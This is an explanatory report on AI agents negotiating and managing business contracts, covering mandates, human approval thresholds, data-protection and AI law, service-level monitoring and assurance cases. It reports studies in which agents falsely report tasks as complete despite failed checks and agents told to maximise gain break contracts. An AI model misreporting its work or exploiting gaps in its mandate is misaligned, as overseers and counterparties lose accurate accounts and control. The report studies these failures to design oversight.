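The checking process can also reveal a secret limit. Suppose a customer offers $3,400 and raises the offer by $50 after each rejection. If the hosting company's agent submits every offer for signature, the program will sign at $3,600, and the customer will learn the minimum price without seeing the mandate. The company should limit the number of attempts and give its agent a higher target price, so that the agent doesn't submit every offer it receives.

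For most contracts between businesses, a simpler solution is for the hosting company's program to sign the finished contract. The customer can check that signature without seeing the mandate. The framework agreement would make any contract with a valid signature binding, even if the company had set its private limits incorrectly. The customer would no longer need to investigate the agent's authority over the price, and the company would bear the risk of errors in its own mandate. However, the customer learns only at the end whether the program will sign, so it could waste time negotiating a deal that the program rejects.

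## When should a human approve a commitment before it is made?

An employee could read a contract before the company commits to it, to catch a bad deal that complies with every rule in the company's mandate or save a good deal that breaks one. Contract law generally doesn't require this, and Article 5 of UNCITRAL's Model Law expressly protects contracts that nobody reviewed. Duties of human review come mostly from data-protection and AI law, and they rarely require approval in advance.

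### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of software that refuses an online credit application. Only individuals have this right, so it doesn't cover the hosting contract between two companies. But a freelance photographer who rents a server in her own name might be able to invoke the right if the hosting company's software ended her contract.

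Article 22's contract exception lets a company automate a decision about a person if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her. The company must still let her ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. She would normally use these rights after the software has decided, so the exception doesn't require anyone to approve the decision first.

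Much depends on what "necessary" means. *When can we carry out this type of processing?*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, covers an older UK version of Article 22. Under this guidance, automation doesn't have to be essential, but it should be a targeted and reasonable way to meet the company's contractual obligations, and the least intrusive one reasonably available. A hosting company that handles thousands of small orders an hour has a better case that automation is necessary than a dealership that sells six cars a day.

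A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve" on everything. Lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, notes that a purely formal confirmation is not enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

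The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen the exception so that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The governments' first draft in response seems to have dropped this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed on their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the EU passes a new law. The UK has already replaced its version with rules that allow most automated decisions if the company offers similar safeguards.

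The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, conclude that a general-purpose agent falls outside this class unless someone puts it to a high-risk use. Deciding which consumers may borrow money is a high-risk use, and setting job applicants' terms of employment probably is too, but negotiating over servers or cars is not. A company that moves a general-purpose agent into a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises this approach because an agent's risks often change when users give it new tools or tasks, whatever its original purpose.

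Under the EU AI Act, even a high-risk system doesn't need human approval for each commitment. The Act requires that people can understand the system well enough to intervene or stop it. Hacker and Holweg doubt that anyone could monitor a fast agent in real time and propose mandatory review intervals for high-risk uses. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the EU postponed the Act's requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

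In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) advises businesses to have a "human in the loop" who actively checks an AI agent's decisions. The examples in the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) describe looser oversight than approving every decision. When an agent handles refunds, an experienced person should regularly review its exchanges with customers, and the company should quickly correct any fault. The guidance isn't binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but breaking the consumer law behind it can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

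Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives more detailed advice in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do, and recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, including those that may create liability, and for irreversible ones, such as making payments and sending messages. Read literally, this advice would cover almost every contract, so a company still has to decide which ones are worth a reviewer's time.

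### When review pays for itself

Reviewing a commitment is worthwhile if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

p × L × c > R

Here p is the chance that the commitment is bad, L is the loss if it is, c is the share of bad commitments that reviewers catch, and R is the cost of one review, including any delay. Dividing both sides by p × c gives the threshold:

L > R / (p × c)

Suppose 1% of commitments are bad, reviewers catch 70% of them, and a review costs $35. Review then saves money on average if a bad commitment would lose more than $35 / (0.01 × 0.7), or $5,000. If reviewers catch only 20%, that threshold rises to $17,500.

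| Share of commitments that are bad | Threshold if reviewers catch 70% | Threshold if reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $175,000 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $17,500 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $3,500 |

The threshold applies to the possible loss, which can be much smaller than the contract price. If the retailer's agent overpays by $200 a month, the retailer loses $2,400 over a year. At a 1% error rate, that is too little to justify a $35 review. An unwanted one-year renewal could cost $48,000. If 1% of contracts contained one, a reviewer who caught 70% of them would save the retailer an average of $336 per contract. A company can estimate this saving separately for each kind of error and add the results.

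The formula leaves out the value lost when reviewers reject good deals. If they reject 2% of good deals, each worth $500 to the company, every review costs about $10 more and the threshold rises from $5,000 to roughly $6,400.

The hardest number to estimate is p. In Sajja and colleagues' catering simulation, about 15% of the contracts were a bad bet for one side. If those contracts were split evenly between the two sides, the threshold at a 70% catch rate would be only about $670. But a reviewer without a calculation tool might misjudge such contracts just as the agents did.

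Software checks on a mandate raise the threshold for human approval. If they stop 80% of bad commitments, p falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the threshold rises from $5,000 to $25,000. The remaining errors are probably also harder for a reviewer to spot. If the reviewer caught only 20% of them, the threshold would be $87,500.

Hacker and Holweg propose a legal list of transactions that AI agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with stronger safeguards. The list could include sales of core assets and commitments above a value such as €1 million, depending on the sector. German law already sets a similar limit on human representatives by barring a general commercial agent from selling the whole business. A fixed limit is easy for a counterparty to check. But €1 million is an ordinary sum in commodity trading and could ruin a café, so most companies would need a much lower threshold of their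 own.

### What a money threshold misses

An unusual clause can make even a small contract dangerous. A $300 software licence might require the buyer to compensate the seller for any lawsuit, with no upper limit. Unfamiliar clauses should therefore go to an employee, whatever the contract's price.

A company can also enter a long contract without human approval if the threshold applies only to monthly payments. A service at $100 a month costs $6,000 over five years, and the company may stop needing it after the first year.

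Approval matters most before an irreversible act. If the retailer's agent orders the wrong hosting plan, the supplier may agree to change it, but if the agent cancels the old hosting contract and the supplier deletes the retailer's data, a refund won't restore the data.

New counterparties deserve more checking because the company has no record of how they behave, and a supplier that hopes for repeat business is more likely to correct an honest error. A company could have a person approve the first few orders from each supplier and then let the agent handle similar ones alone.

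Small errors can also add up. An agent that accepts the same $300 mistake in 2,000 contracts costs its company $600,000 without triggering review at a $5,000 threshold. A reviewer could prevent this by checking the first contract with a new clause, or the first few after the vendor updates the model. The company should also total related orders, since either side's software may split a large purchase into several orders below the limit.

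### How many errors reviewers catch

People are bad at spotting rare errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The 30% miss rate happens to match the 70% catch rate in the example above. Contract reviewers may do worse, because a harmful clause can look ordinary even when read carefully.

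Reviewers also tend to trust a machine's suggestion, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Classifying a scan differs from vetoing a contract, but the results suggest that a junior reviewer who sees the agent's recommendation first could realistically catch as few as 20% of its mistakes.

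People asked to look only at what the software flags may miss problems it fails to flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit. Students who relied on an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to point out, while students without an aid missed 3%.

Frequent approval requests can make human review less reliable. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug-safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but a person who has learned to dismiss alerts may dismiss an important one. Users of AI agents also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let its coding agent act without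 asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

Lawyers do fairly well when they review contracts without AI. In a 2018 test by LawGeex, a company that sold contract-review software, 20 lawyers found 85% of the issues in five confidentiality agreements, taking an average of 92 minutes, or about 18 minutes per agreement. At that pace, a $35 review is plausible for a short contract if the reviewer costs about $115 an hour. In a 2025 comparison by Vals AI, which evaluates AI products, lawyers scored 80% on revising contracts and the best AI tool scored 65%, though AI tools have improved since then.

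Neither test had lawyers check a contract that an AI system had already negotiated or approved. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz and colleagues, comes closer. It reports an experiment in which 127 law students did legal tasks with or without AI. Those who used o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, produced better work overall but also left more invented material in it. Because the participants were students and the tasks went beyond contracts, the study doesn't provide a catch rate for the formula.

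IMDA suggests that companies track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Rare rejections and fast replies may mean that reviewers approve everything without reading it. But a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because if only 1% of contracts are bad, a perfect reviewer will also approve 99%.

Adding test contracts with known errors to the review queue would be more informative. If reviewers catch 70 of 100, they probably catch between about 60% and 80% of errors of that kind. The test contracts also make errors more common in the queue, which should keep reviewers more alert. The company must make sure that an approved test contract never reaches a counterparty.

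IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, with a written justification for high-risk decisions. But if the purchasing agent misread a renewal clause, its summary may leave the clause out. A program that compares the contract word by word with the company's standard terms would give the reviewer a safer starting point.

### Four ways to arrange approval

A company doesn't have to choose between reading every contract in advance and reading none. The main alternatives differ in how much certainty they give the counterparty:

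| Arrangement | When the counterparty can rely on the deal | Main drawback for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each deal | Once the company accepts, after review | Review is slow, and the counterparty may withdraw |
| Sampling after the event | Immediately | Bad deals usually remain binding |
| "Subject to approval" offers | Once a named person approves the agreed terms | The counterparty may hold back its best offer |
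| Short cancellation period | Once the period ends | The counterparty may charge for the uncertainty |

If the retailer's manager reviews the hosting company's offer before anyone accepts it, the hosting company gets a clear answer but has to wait for it. The retailer can lose the deal during the wait, because under English and US common law the hosting company can usually withdraw its offer until the retailer accepts. German law normally holds the hosting company to its offer for a reasonable time.

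Sampling gives the counterparty the most certainty and is much cheaper than reviewing every contract. Suppose a company makes 10,000 small contracts a year, of which 1% are bad. Reviewing them all at $35 each would cost $350,000 and catch 70 of the 100 bad ones. Reviewing 427 chosen at random would cost about $15,000 and give the company a 95% chance of finding at least one bad contract. If a fault affected 10% of contracts, 42 reviews would be enough for the same chance. Sampling works well for finding recurring faults, but it can't prevent a single disastrous contract.

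With a "subject to approval" offer, the agent settles the terms but tells the other side that there is no contract until a named person confirms. Until then, either side can walk away. The supplier may meanwhile keep servers free for a customer that never commits. It may also suspect that the approver will come back with one more demand, as car salespeople sometimes do after "checking with the manager". A deadline for approval, such as noon the next working day, would limit both problems.

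The company must also act as though the deal is still open until a human approves it. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Molkerei Alois Müller* (2010), two companies had agreed that their contract would not take effect until both had signed it. They went ahead with the work without signing, and the UK Supreme Court held that they had waived the requirement by their conduct. If the retailer's software starts using the servers and paying invoices before the manager approves, the retailer could lose its right to refuse.

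Hacker and Holweg suggest a "traffic light" that would show an AI agent's level of authority to people as a colour and to other software as data. A seller's program could then detect from the start that the retailer's agent may negotiate but not accept an offer.

A cancellation period lets the deal start at once. EU consumers already have 14 days to withdraw from most purchases made at a distance, but two businesses usually have to agree on such a right themselves. If only the retailer can cancel, the arrangement is costly for the supplier. At $4,000 a month, holding the servers idle for two days would cost about $267. If hosting prices fell by 5% in that time, the retailer could save $2,400 over the year by cancelling and buying again. A cancellation fee could cover the idle servers. To stop the retailer from using the period to shop around, the contract could allow cancellation only for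 specified errors, such as a clause that the retailer's published purchasing terms prohibit.

Sampling is usually best for routine orders with small possible losses, because it doesn't delay the supplier. For a large or unusual contract, the manager should approve the deal before acceptance, and the supplier should know when to expect an answer. A cancellation period is suitable when the retailer needs service immediately and prices change slowly. Prior approval is much better if the agent's first act under the contract would be to delete data or make a payment that the retailer can't recover.

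## What changes when AI systems negotiate and manage service levels?

A manager approves a hosting contract's price and clauses once, but the service-level agreement (SLA) inside it requires decisions for as long as the contract runs. Every month, someone has to work out how long the servers were down, whether that broke the promise of 99.9% uptime, what the hosting company owes, and whether the promise should change. A company can review a contract carefully and then leave all these later decisions to software.

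### Decisions that repeat every month

At each step, both companies have something to gain from a slanted result:

| Decision | How the hosting company could gain | How the retailer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the target | Promise more than the servers can deliver, to win the sale | Demand a target it doesn't need, hoping to collect credits |
| Measuring the service | Record outages as planned maintenance | Count faults in its own network as outages |
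| Declaring a breach | Leave out doubtful minutes | Claim every doubtful minute |
| Granting a credit | Offer a smaller sum in return for a waiver | Claim twice for one outage |
| Renegotiating | Lower the target before a bad month ends | Demand a price cut after every outage |

The company that writes the software's instructions has a stake in the outcome, even though the software does not. If an agent that measures outages is told to maximise its principal's gain, as the contract-breaking agents in Sajja and colleagues' simulation were, it might resolve every doubtful case in its principal's favour.

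The most complete published designs for this loop come from research on mobile networks, where an operator can divide its network into "slices" and reserve each for a particular customer or use. *An Agentic AI Control Plane for 6G Network Slice Orchestration* (2026) describes a system of five agents. A trading agent works out what a customer needs and reasons about price and availability, two others plan and deploy the slice, and a monitoring agent checks whether it meets the SLA. A policy agent enforces safety and other limits. This division of work may help the operator catch mistakes, but a customer has little reason to assume the seller's monitoring agent is neutral.

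### Service levels that software can read

Software can manage a service-level agreement only if the terms are precise enough to compute. An early standard for this, WS-Agreement, came out in 2007. StandICT.eu's *Web Services Agreement Specification* describes it as covering an agreement from creation through monitoring to expiry. Terms can bind the customer as well as the provider, and each term's status is fulfilled, violated or not determined.

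A "not determined" result matters when the monitor fails, because nobody then knows whether the service was up. The contract has to specify how to count those minutes. Counting them as uptime benefits the hosting company whenever its monitor breaks, while counting them as downtime lets the retailer gain by blocking the monitor. It would be fairer to use a second monitor's readings and refer any remaining gaps to a person.

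Under the original WS-Agreement standard, a customer could only accept or reject an offer. *WS-Agreement Negotiation* (Waeldrich, 2010), a draft extension, allows several rounds of non-binding offers. In one example, a customer asks for 128 machines with 8 GB of memory each. The provider has only 96, so it offers those plus 32 smaller machines at a lower price. The published version, StandICT.eu's *WS-Agreement Negotiation Version 1.0*, also lets the parties renegotiate an existing agreement.

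Service-level terms can follow a standard format and still be unreasonable. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC warn in *Cloud computing — Service level agreement (SLA) framework* (2018) that some providers define availability so oddly that a service could be down most of the time and still score 100%. Other definitions let the provider alone decide the result.

One of the standard's sample clauses counts server errors as downtime only if they occur in at least two consecutive one-minute intervals. A service that returned errors every other minute would be useless for half the month, but none of those errors would count as downtime.

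The standard therefore gives a model for writing out a metric's formula, rules and parameters, and a format that software can check. Newer guidance, ISO/IEC's *Best practices for using the cloud service level agreement (SLA) metric model* (2025), says that uptime percentages still differ significantly because providers define downtime differently. A purchasing agent that picks the highest percentage may thus choose the worse service.

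*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) extends the idea to services that AI agents provide. It defines a language in which a company can state which agent a promise covers, when the promise applies, what threshold the agent must meet and how uncertain a measurement is. In the paper's example, the agent must start replying in under one second on average over the last ten messages. The agent can meet that threshold despite a slow reply, since nine replies that start after half a second and one that starts after five seconds average 0.95 seconds.

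AgentSLA is an early proposal. Jouneaux and Cabot had only partly validated its list of quality measures, and users couldn't add their own. Agents using Google's Agent2Agent messaging protocol would ignore the SLA because it wasn't part of that standard. The design also doesn't describe service credits, the compensation a provider owes for missing the promised service level.

Software could also enforce the terms. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), both parties sign a formal contract, and a program run by a third party they trust blocks any agent action that lacks a proof of compliance. The paper acknowledges that enforcement can't fix an agreement with the wrong terms. If the hosting contract used the faulty downtime clause, the retailer would get no compensation for a service that failed every other minute, even with perfect enforcement.

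### How 400 acceptable contracts lose $200,000

Suppose the hosting company's sales agent finds that customers sign more readily when it promises 99.99% availability instead of 99.9%. Over a 30-day month, that allows 4.32 minutes of downtime. The service needs three components to work at the same time, say the servers, a database and a login system, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the service is available for

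0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.70%

of the month, which means about 130 minutes of downtime. The agent has promised a service 30 times more reliable than the one the company has.

The promise would be broken whether or not the three components fail independently. Even if they always failed at the same moment, there would be about 43 minutes of downtime, ten times the limit.

The agent signs 400 of these contracts at $2,000 a month, each with a 25% credit for a missed target. The company's mandate allows credits of up to $500 per contract, so each contract is within the limit. But all 400 customers use the same three components, so one outage longer than 4.32 minutes breaches every contract. The company then owes $200,000 in credits out of monthly revenue of $800,000.

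The company may not notice the problem at first, because 130 minutes is a long-run average. If every outage lasted two hours and outages came at random, about a third of months would have none. An agent that looked only at last month's record might see 100% availability and keep selling. Over many months, the credits would average about $132,000 a month, which amounts to a hidden price cut of more than 16%.

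### Checking capacity before making a promise

The simplest protection is to have a deterministic program calculate what the service can deliver, based on its design and long-run record, before the agent offers a target. The company could also improve the service first. If each component had a backup and all six failed independently, expected downtime would fall to about eight seconds a month. But real backups often share a power supply or receive the same faulty update, so the program shouldn't assume independence without evidence.

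Even a target below the average availability can be risky. A promise of 99.5% allows 216 minutes of downtime a month. A service that averages 130 minutes, in random two-hour outages, would still miss that target in about 29% of months, because two or more outages would fall in the same month. The program therefore has to estimate how often bad months occur.

Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, tested negotiation between AI agents in a simulated mobile network. Two agents divided bandwidth and computing power between their slices of the network, one of which had a service-level agreement (SLA) limiting delays to 10 milliseconds. When the agents judged proposals by average delay, that slice broke its SLA 11 times in 200 trials. When they used the worst expected delays and kept a 20% safety margin, it never did. The cautious agents saved less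 energy, mostly 2% to 15%, compared with 26% to 30% for the others.

The experiment does not test whether language models neglect bad outcomes by themselves, because the researchers programmed the rule based on averages. Zero breaches in 200 trials is also compatible with a breach rate of up to about 1.5%. Some reported figures are hard to reconcile. For the agents that used averages, the paper reports that only one delay in 100,000 exceeded 7.4 milliseconds, although the same slice broke a 10-millisecond limit 11 times. The general lesson is sound despite these reasons for caution about the exact numbers.

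A capacity check works best if the agent can't ignore it. In *Agoran* (2025), another design for mobile networks, an optimisation program first finds ways to share the network that stay within its total capacity and meet each slice's requirements. The language-model agents then choose among three of these. *Symbiotic Agents* (2025) uses a looser method. The prompt gives 55 to 65 megabits per second as the probable range for the best speed but allows proposals from 0 to 100, so the agent can still propose a speed outside the suggested range.

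### Capping total exposure

The capacity check would have stopped the 99.99% promise, but even a realistic promise can create too much risk if enough customers have it in their contracts. The company therefore also needs to limit the total credits that a single failure could trigger across all its contracts.

Suppose the company sets that limit at $60,000. With credits of $500 each, the agent can sign up to 120 contracts that depend on the same components. For the next customer, it has to offer a smaller credit, use separate equipment or ask a manager. If the company wants all 400 customers on the same equipment, the credit can't exceed $150 each, or 7.5% of the monthly fee.

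The program should group contracts by the components they share. A simple total would be the same for 400 customers on one database as for 400 customers spread over 20 databases, although a single failure would cost far more in the first case. As with any shared limit, the program must also reserve room for each new contract before the agent signs it.

Enforcing each contract separately doesn't solve this problem. The method in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, for example, covers one agent under one contract, so all 400 hosting contracts could pass its checks.

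### Independent measurement

An agent's own report is poor evidence that it has met a service level. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested this with seven models on a live data-storage service. Each agent was a customer of the service and had 30 seconds to copy a file to another site, or delete it everywhere, and confirm that it had done so. A separate program checked the files every few seconds until the deadline.

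Without any deliberate fault, the agents missed the deadline in 23 of 56 copying tasks and 16 of 56 deletion tasks. The researchers compared four ways of deciding whether a task had succeeded:

| Method | Missed copying tasks accepted (of 23) | Successful copying tasks not accepted (of 33) | Missed deletion tasks accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No failed calls or health alarms | 14 | 1 | 11 |
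| AI judge reading the agent's record | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One check when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The agents had usually checked the result before wrongly reporting success. Some reported success even though the check showed that nothing had arrived, while others treated a submitted transfer as a finished one. The AI judge accepted no failures, but it was too strict to be useful because it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions.

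Telling the agents the exact target and deadline reduced missed copying tasks from 23 to 8 out of 56 in a same-day comparison. But the agents still reported six of those eight as complete, so clearer instructions didn't make their reports reliable.

Orzechowski and colleagues then let the separate program decide when a copying task was complete and order another attempt if necessary. It accepted 109 of 112 tasks, and later checks contradicted none of those acceptances. This added 5% to 17% to the cost of using the two models whose charges they could measure, not counting the checking program's infrastructure. They studied only two tasks on one service. The agents also weren't trying to deceive anyone, so a dishonest supplier might be harder to catch.

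A late success in this system doesn't erase the missed deadline, and an SLA should work the same way. If the hosting company restores the servers after two hours, its agent shouldn't be able to delete the record of the breach when it marks the outage as resolved.

The companies could name an outside monitoring service in the hosting contract and let both sides read its raw data. The monitoring service should test what the retailer needs, such as logging in and saving an order, from several locations. A test that only checks whether the server responds could pass while the database is down. Maintenance should count as planned only if the hosting company announced it beforehand.

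### Automatic credits and waivers

After an independent monitor records a breach, a simple program should calculate the credit from a fixed formula. This protects the company from an AI agent that offers every angry customer a free month.

Automatic payment still needs a limit, because a faulty monitor could falsely report an outage for all 400 customers at once. The company might pay credits automatically up to $10,000 a day and have an employee check the monitor before it pays more. If the employee confirms the outage, the company should still owe the full amount, and the contract should set a deadline for paying it.

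Waivers need stricter control because they are easy to overlook. After an outage, the hosting company's agent might offer the retailer $100 immediately in exchange for giving up any other claims for the month. If the retailer's agent accepts before the monitor finishes its calculation, the retailer could lose a $500 credit. The mandate should therefore treat a waiver like any other commitment and include a barred-clause rule that sends it to an employee.

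The formula can also create bad incentives. With a flat 25% credit, a five-minute outage costs the company as much as a five-hour one, so once it has missed the target, the credit gives it no incentive to restore service quickly. A credit that rises with the length of the outage would fix this, but the exposure limit must then be based on the largest possible credit.

### Stopping renegotiation loops

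Two agents that can change a contract at any time may keep changing it. Suppose the retailer's agent asks for a 2% discount after every outage, and the hosting company's agent is allowed to grant up to 2% at a time. After ten discounts, the $4,000 monthly fee has fallen to about $3,270. Each discount was within the limit, but together they cut the fee by 18%. The limit in the agent's mandate should therefore apply to the total change from the original contract.

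The companies could also limit how often their agents renegotiate, for example to once per billing period. WS-Agreement Negotiation lets the parties limit the number of rounds or set an expiry time. If the agents don't reach a deal in time, the existing terms should continue. Chergui and colleagues' algorithm instead returns the agents' latest proposals after five rounds, even if the agents haven't agreed. That may be tolerable when an operator is dividing up its own network, but in a commercial contract it would impose terms that one side never accepted.

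Changes to a service level should apply only from the next month. Otherwise, the hosting company's agent could offer a small discount for a lower target just before the monitor records a breach.

Another way to prevent loops is to keep the language model out of routine adjustments. In *Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing* (2026), a model turns an operator's written instruction into a priority for each network slice. Simpler programs then bid for capacity in repeated auctions, without calling the model again until the operator gives a new instruction. But if the model misreads the instruction, every later auction repeats the mistake until somebody notices.

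### When the service is itself an AI system

So far, the service has been hosting, and a retailer can tell fairly easily whether hosting works. Suppose the retailer also rents an AI agent that answers customers' complaints and issues refunds. The agent could be available every minute of the month and still refund the wrong people.

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that, besides the usual promises about availability and speed, contracts for services performed by AI agents should state how much uncertainty is acceptable, how much of the work somebody checks, and how much the agent may spend. It recommends a spending limit because an agent can retry a task or delegate parts of it to other agents.

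An agent can meet a promise of accuracy alone by passing every difficult complaint to an employee and answering only the easy ones. The retailer should therefore ask for two figures, such as that the agent resolves at least 80% of complaints without help and that at least 95% of those resolutions are correct. The contract also has to define "correct". A refund might count as correct if the customer was entitled to it under the retailer's policy and the right amount reached the right account.

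*Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes combining several measures into one score. Each condition has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract if the weights of the conditions it meets total at least a set threshold. This is flexible, but it can hide a serious failure. If accuracy has a weight of 0.3, speed 0.4 and completeness 0.3, an agent can reach a threshold of 0.7 without being accurate. The framework also allows a separate minimum quality level, which should cover anything essential, such as paying the right person.

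The parties can check a random sample of answers, but the result is only an estimate. If reviewers check 200 answers and find 186 correct, or 93%, the agent's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 89% to 96%, so the result doesn't show that accuracy fell below a promised 95%.

If the supplier owed a credit whenever the sample fell below 95%, an agent that was exactly 95% accurate would trigger a credit by chance in about five months of the year. The contract could instead define a breach as 184 or fewer correct answers, which would keep the rate of false alarms below 5%. But an agent whose accuracy had dropped to 93% would then go undetected in about two months out of three. Combining several months' samples makes both errors less likely but delays the result.

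Someone must also grade the sample, and each side has reason to distrust the other's grader. Where possible, the grader should check what happened, such as whether a refund reached the account, because the AI judge in Orzechowski and colleagues' study did badly when it could read only the agent's record. For matters of judgement, each side could grade the same cases separately and send disagreements to a third reviewer.

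Accuracy also depends on the questions the agent receives. If the retailer launches a confusing new returns policy, the agent may make more mistakes without having become worse. To check whether the agent itself has changed, the parties can also test it each month on a fixed set of past complaints, kept secret from the supplier so that it can't tune the agent to them.

AgentSLA includes a measure of drift that subtracts the average for the previous period from the average for the latest one. This would catch a sudden drop but could miss a slow decline. If accuracy fell by half a percentage point every month, each comparison would look harmless, but accuracy would be six points lower after a year. Comparing the latest results with those at signing would reveal the decline.

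### When the underlying model changes

Many companies that sell AI agents build them on another company's model. If the model's maker retunes or replaces it, the agent may start making different decisions while the service stays online. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, report that agent suppliers often refuse to guarantee the model's behaviour because they don't own it.

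The suppliers have a reasonable case, because they buy access to the model on standard terms that they can't realistically negotiate. They often learn of a change when everyone else does. They didn't train the model and can't test every answer it might give. If they compensate a customer for a change they didn't make, they may be unable to recover the money from the model's maker. According to a second Mondaq article, on UK contracts, suppliers usually won't guarantee the accuracy of an agent's output and typically promise only reasonable care or good industry practice in building and running the agent.

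Customers reply that the supplier chose the model, has the contract with its maker and charges for the combined service. The retailer usually has no contract with the model's maker. Customers can also point to the early years of cloud computing, when suppliers argued that an outage at their cloud provider was like a power cut and not their responsibility. According to the lawyers, customers pushed back, and suppliers managed the risk with backup systems, insurance and higher prices.

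The cloud comparison only partly supports the customers. A supplier can prepare for an outage by keeping a second data centre ready, and it still controls what its own product does. But it can't keep a perfect substitute for a model, because another model may judge the same complaint differently. Still, a changed model affects the core of what the customer pays for, so a contract that excludes all responsibility for such changes leaves the customer with very little.

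According to another Mondaq article, firms that build and integrate agents for companies charge a premium if they must commit to performance before they have studied the customer's business. A trial period would give both sides real figures to base the commitment on.

A workable compromise is for the supplier to promise what it controls. It can promise to use a fixed version of the model for as long as the maker offers one, pass on notice of any change promptly, run the secret test set before and after the change, and keep a tested substitute ready. Until it approves the new version, the retailer could reduce the agent's authority, for example by letting the agent recommend refunds but not pay them. If the agent no longer meets the agreed standard, the retailer should be able to end the contract, with a refund and help moving the work elsewhere.

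The supplier can also reasonably promise a measured level of accuracy if it can base the figure on a trial and the credit is limited. Its strongest reason for caution is that one change to a model that 400 customers depend on could breach all their contracts in the same week. This risk of simultaneous breaches, which also made the hosting promise so expensive, justifies a cap on total credits and a higher price. But the supplier can test a new model once on behalf of all 400 customers, so the risk doesn't justify leaving each of them to discover the change alone.

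## How can a firm show that an AI negotiator is fit to be given authority?

Before the hosting company lets its sales agent sign contracts alone, its directors will want evidence that the agent is ready, and its insurer and larger customers may want it too. A high score on a public test is weak evidence, because the test used other contracts and customers. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail have long used a more demanding format, called a safety case or assurance case. It is a written argument that starts from a specific claim and gives evidence for each step.

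The hosting company might claim that when the agent negotiates standard hosting contracts with small businesses, fewer than one negotiation in 1,000 ends in a commitment that the sales director's mandate doesn't allow. Tests can show how often the agent tries to make such a commitment. Limits outside the model, such as the program that checks each contract before signing, should stop most attempts. Monitoring should find those that get through, so the company can withdraw the agent's authority before they accumulate.

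The claim covers only standard contracts with small businesses, so it wouldn't justify letting the agent negotiate with a bank's lawyers. It also covers commitments made in chat, which the checking program might not stop, so evidence about that program alone can't support it.

### What clean test runs prove

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 simulated negotiations without an unauthorised commitment. The true rate could still be above zero, because the company may have been lucky. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n trials is

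(1 − p)^n

The upper limit on the failure rate p is the value at which the chance of n clean runs falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, as it claimed.

At 50,000 negotiations a year, a rate of 0.1% means 50 unauthorised commitments. If other limits cap the loss on each at $500, they would cost at most $25,000 in total. But 50 is far too many if any of them could include a promise of unlimited compensation. To show that it should expect less than one breach a year, the company would need 150,000 runs without a breach.

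A single breach raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 4,700 runs to support the same claim. It can't just repeat the test until it gets 3,000 runs without a breach. An agent that meets the claim can also fail the test by bad luck. One with a true breach rate of 0.05%, half of what the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a breach.

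The same rule applies to published experiments. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's main experiment accepted no loss-making contracts, but they took part in only about 720 negotiations. That result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.4%, or about 200 such contracts a year at the hosting company's volume.

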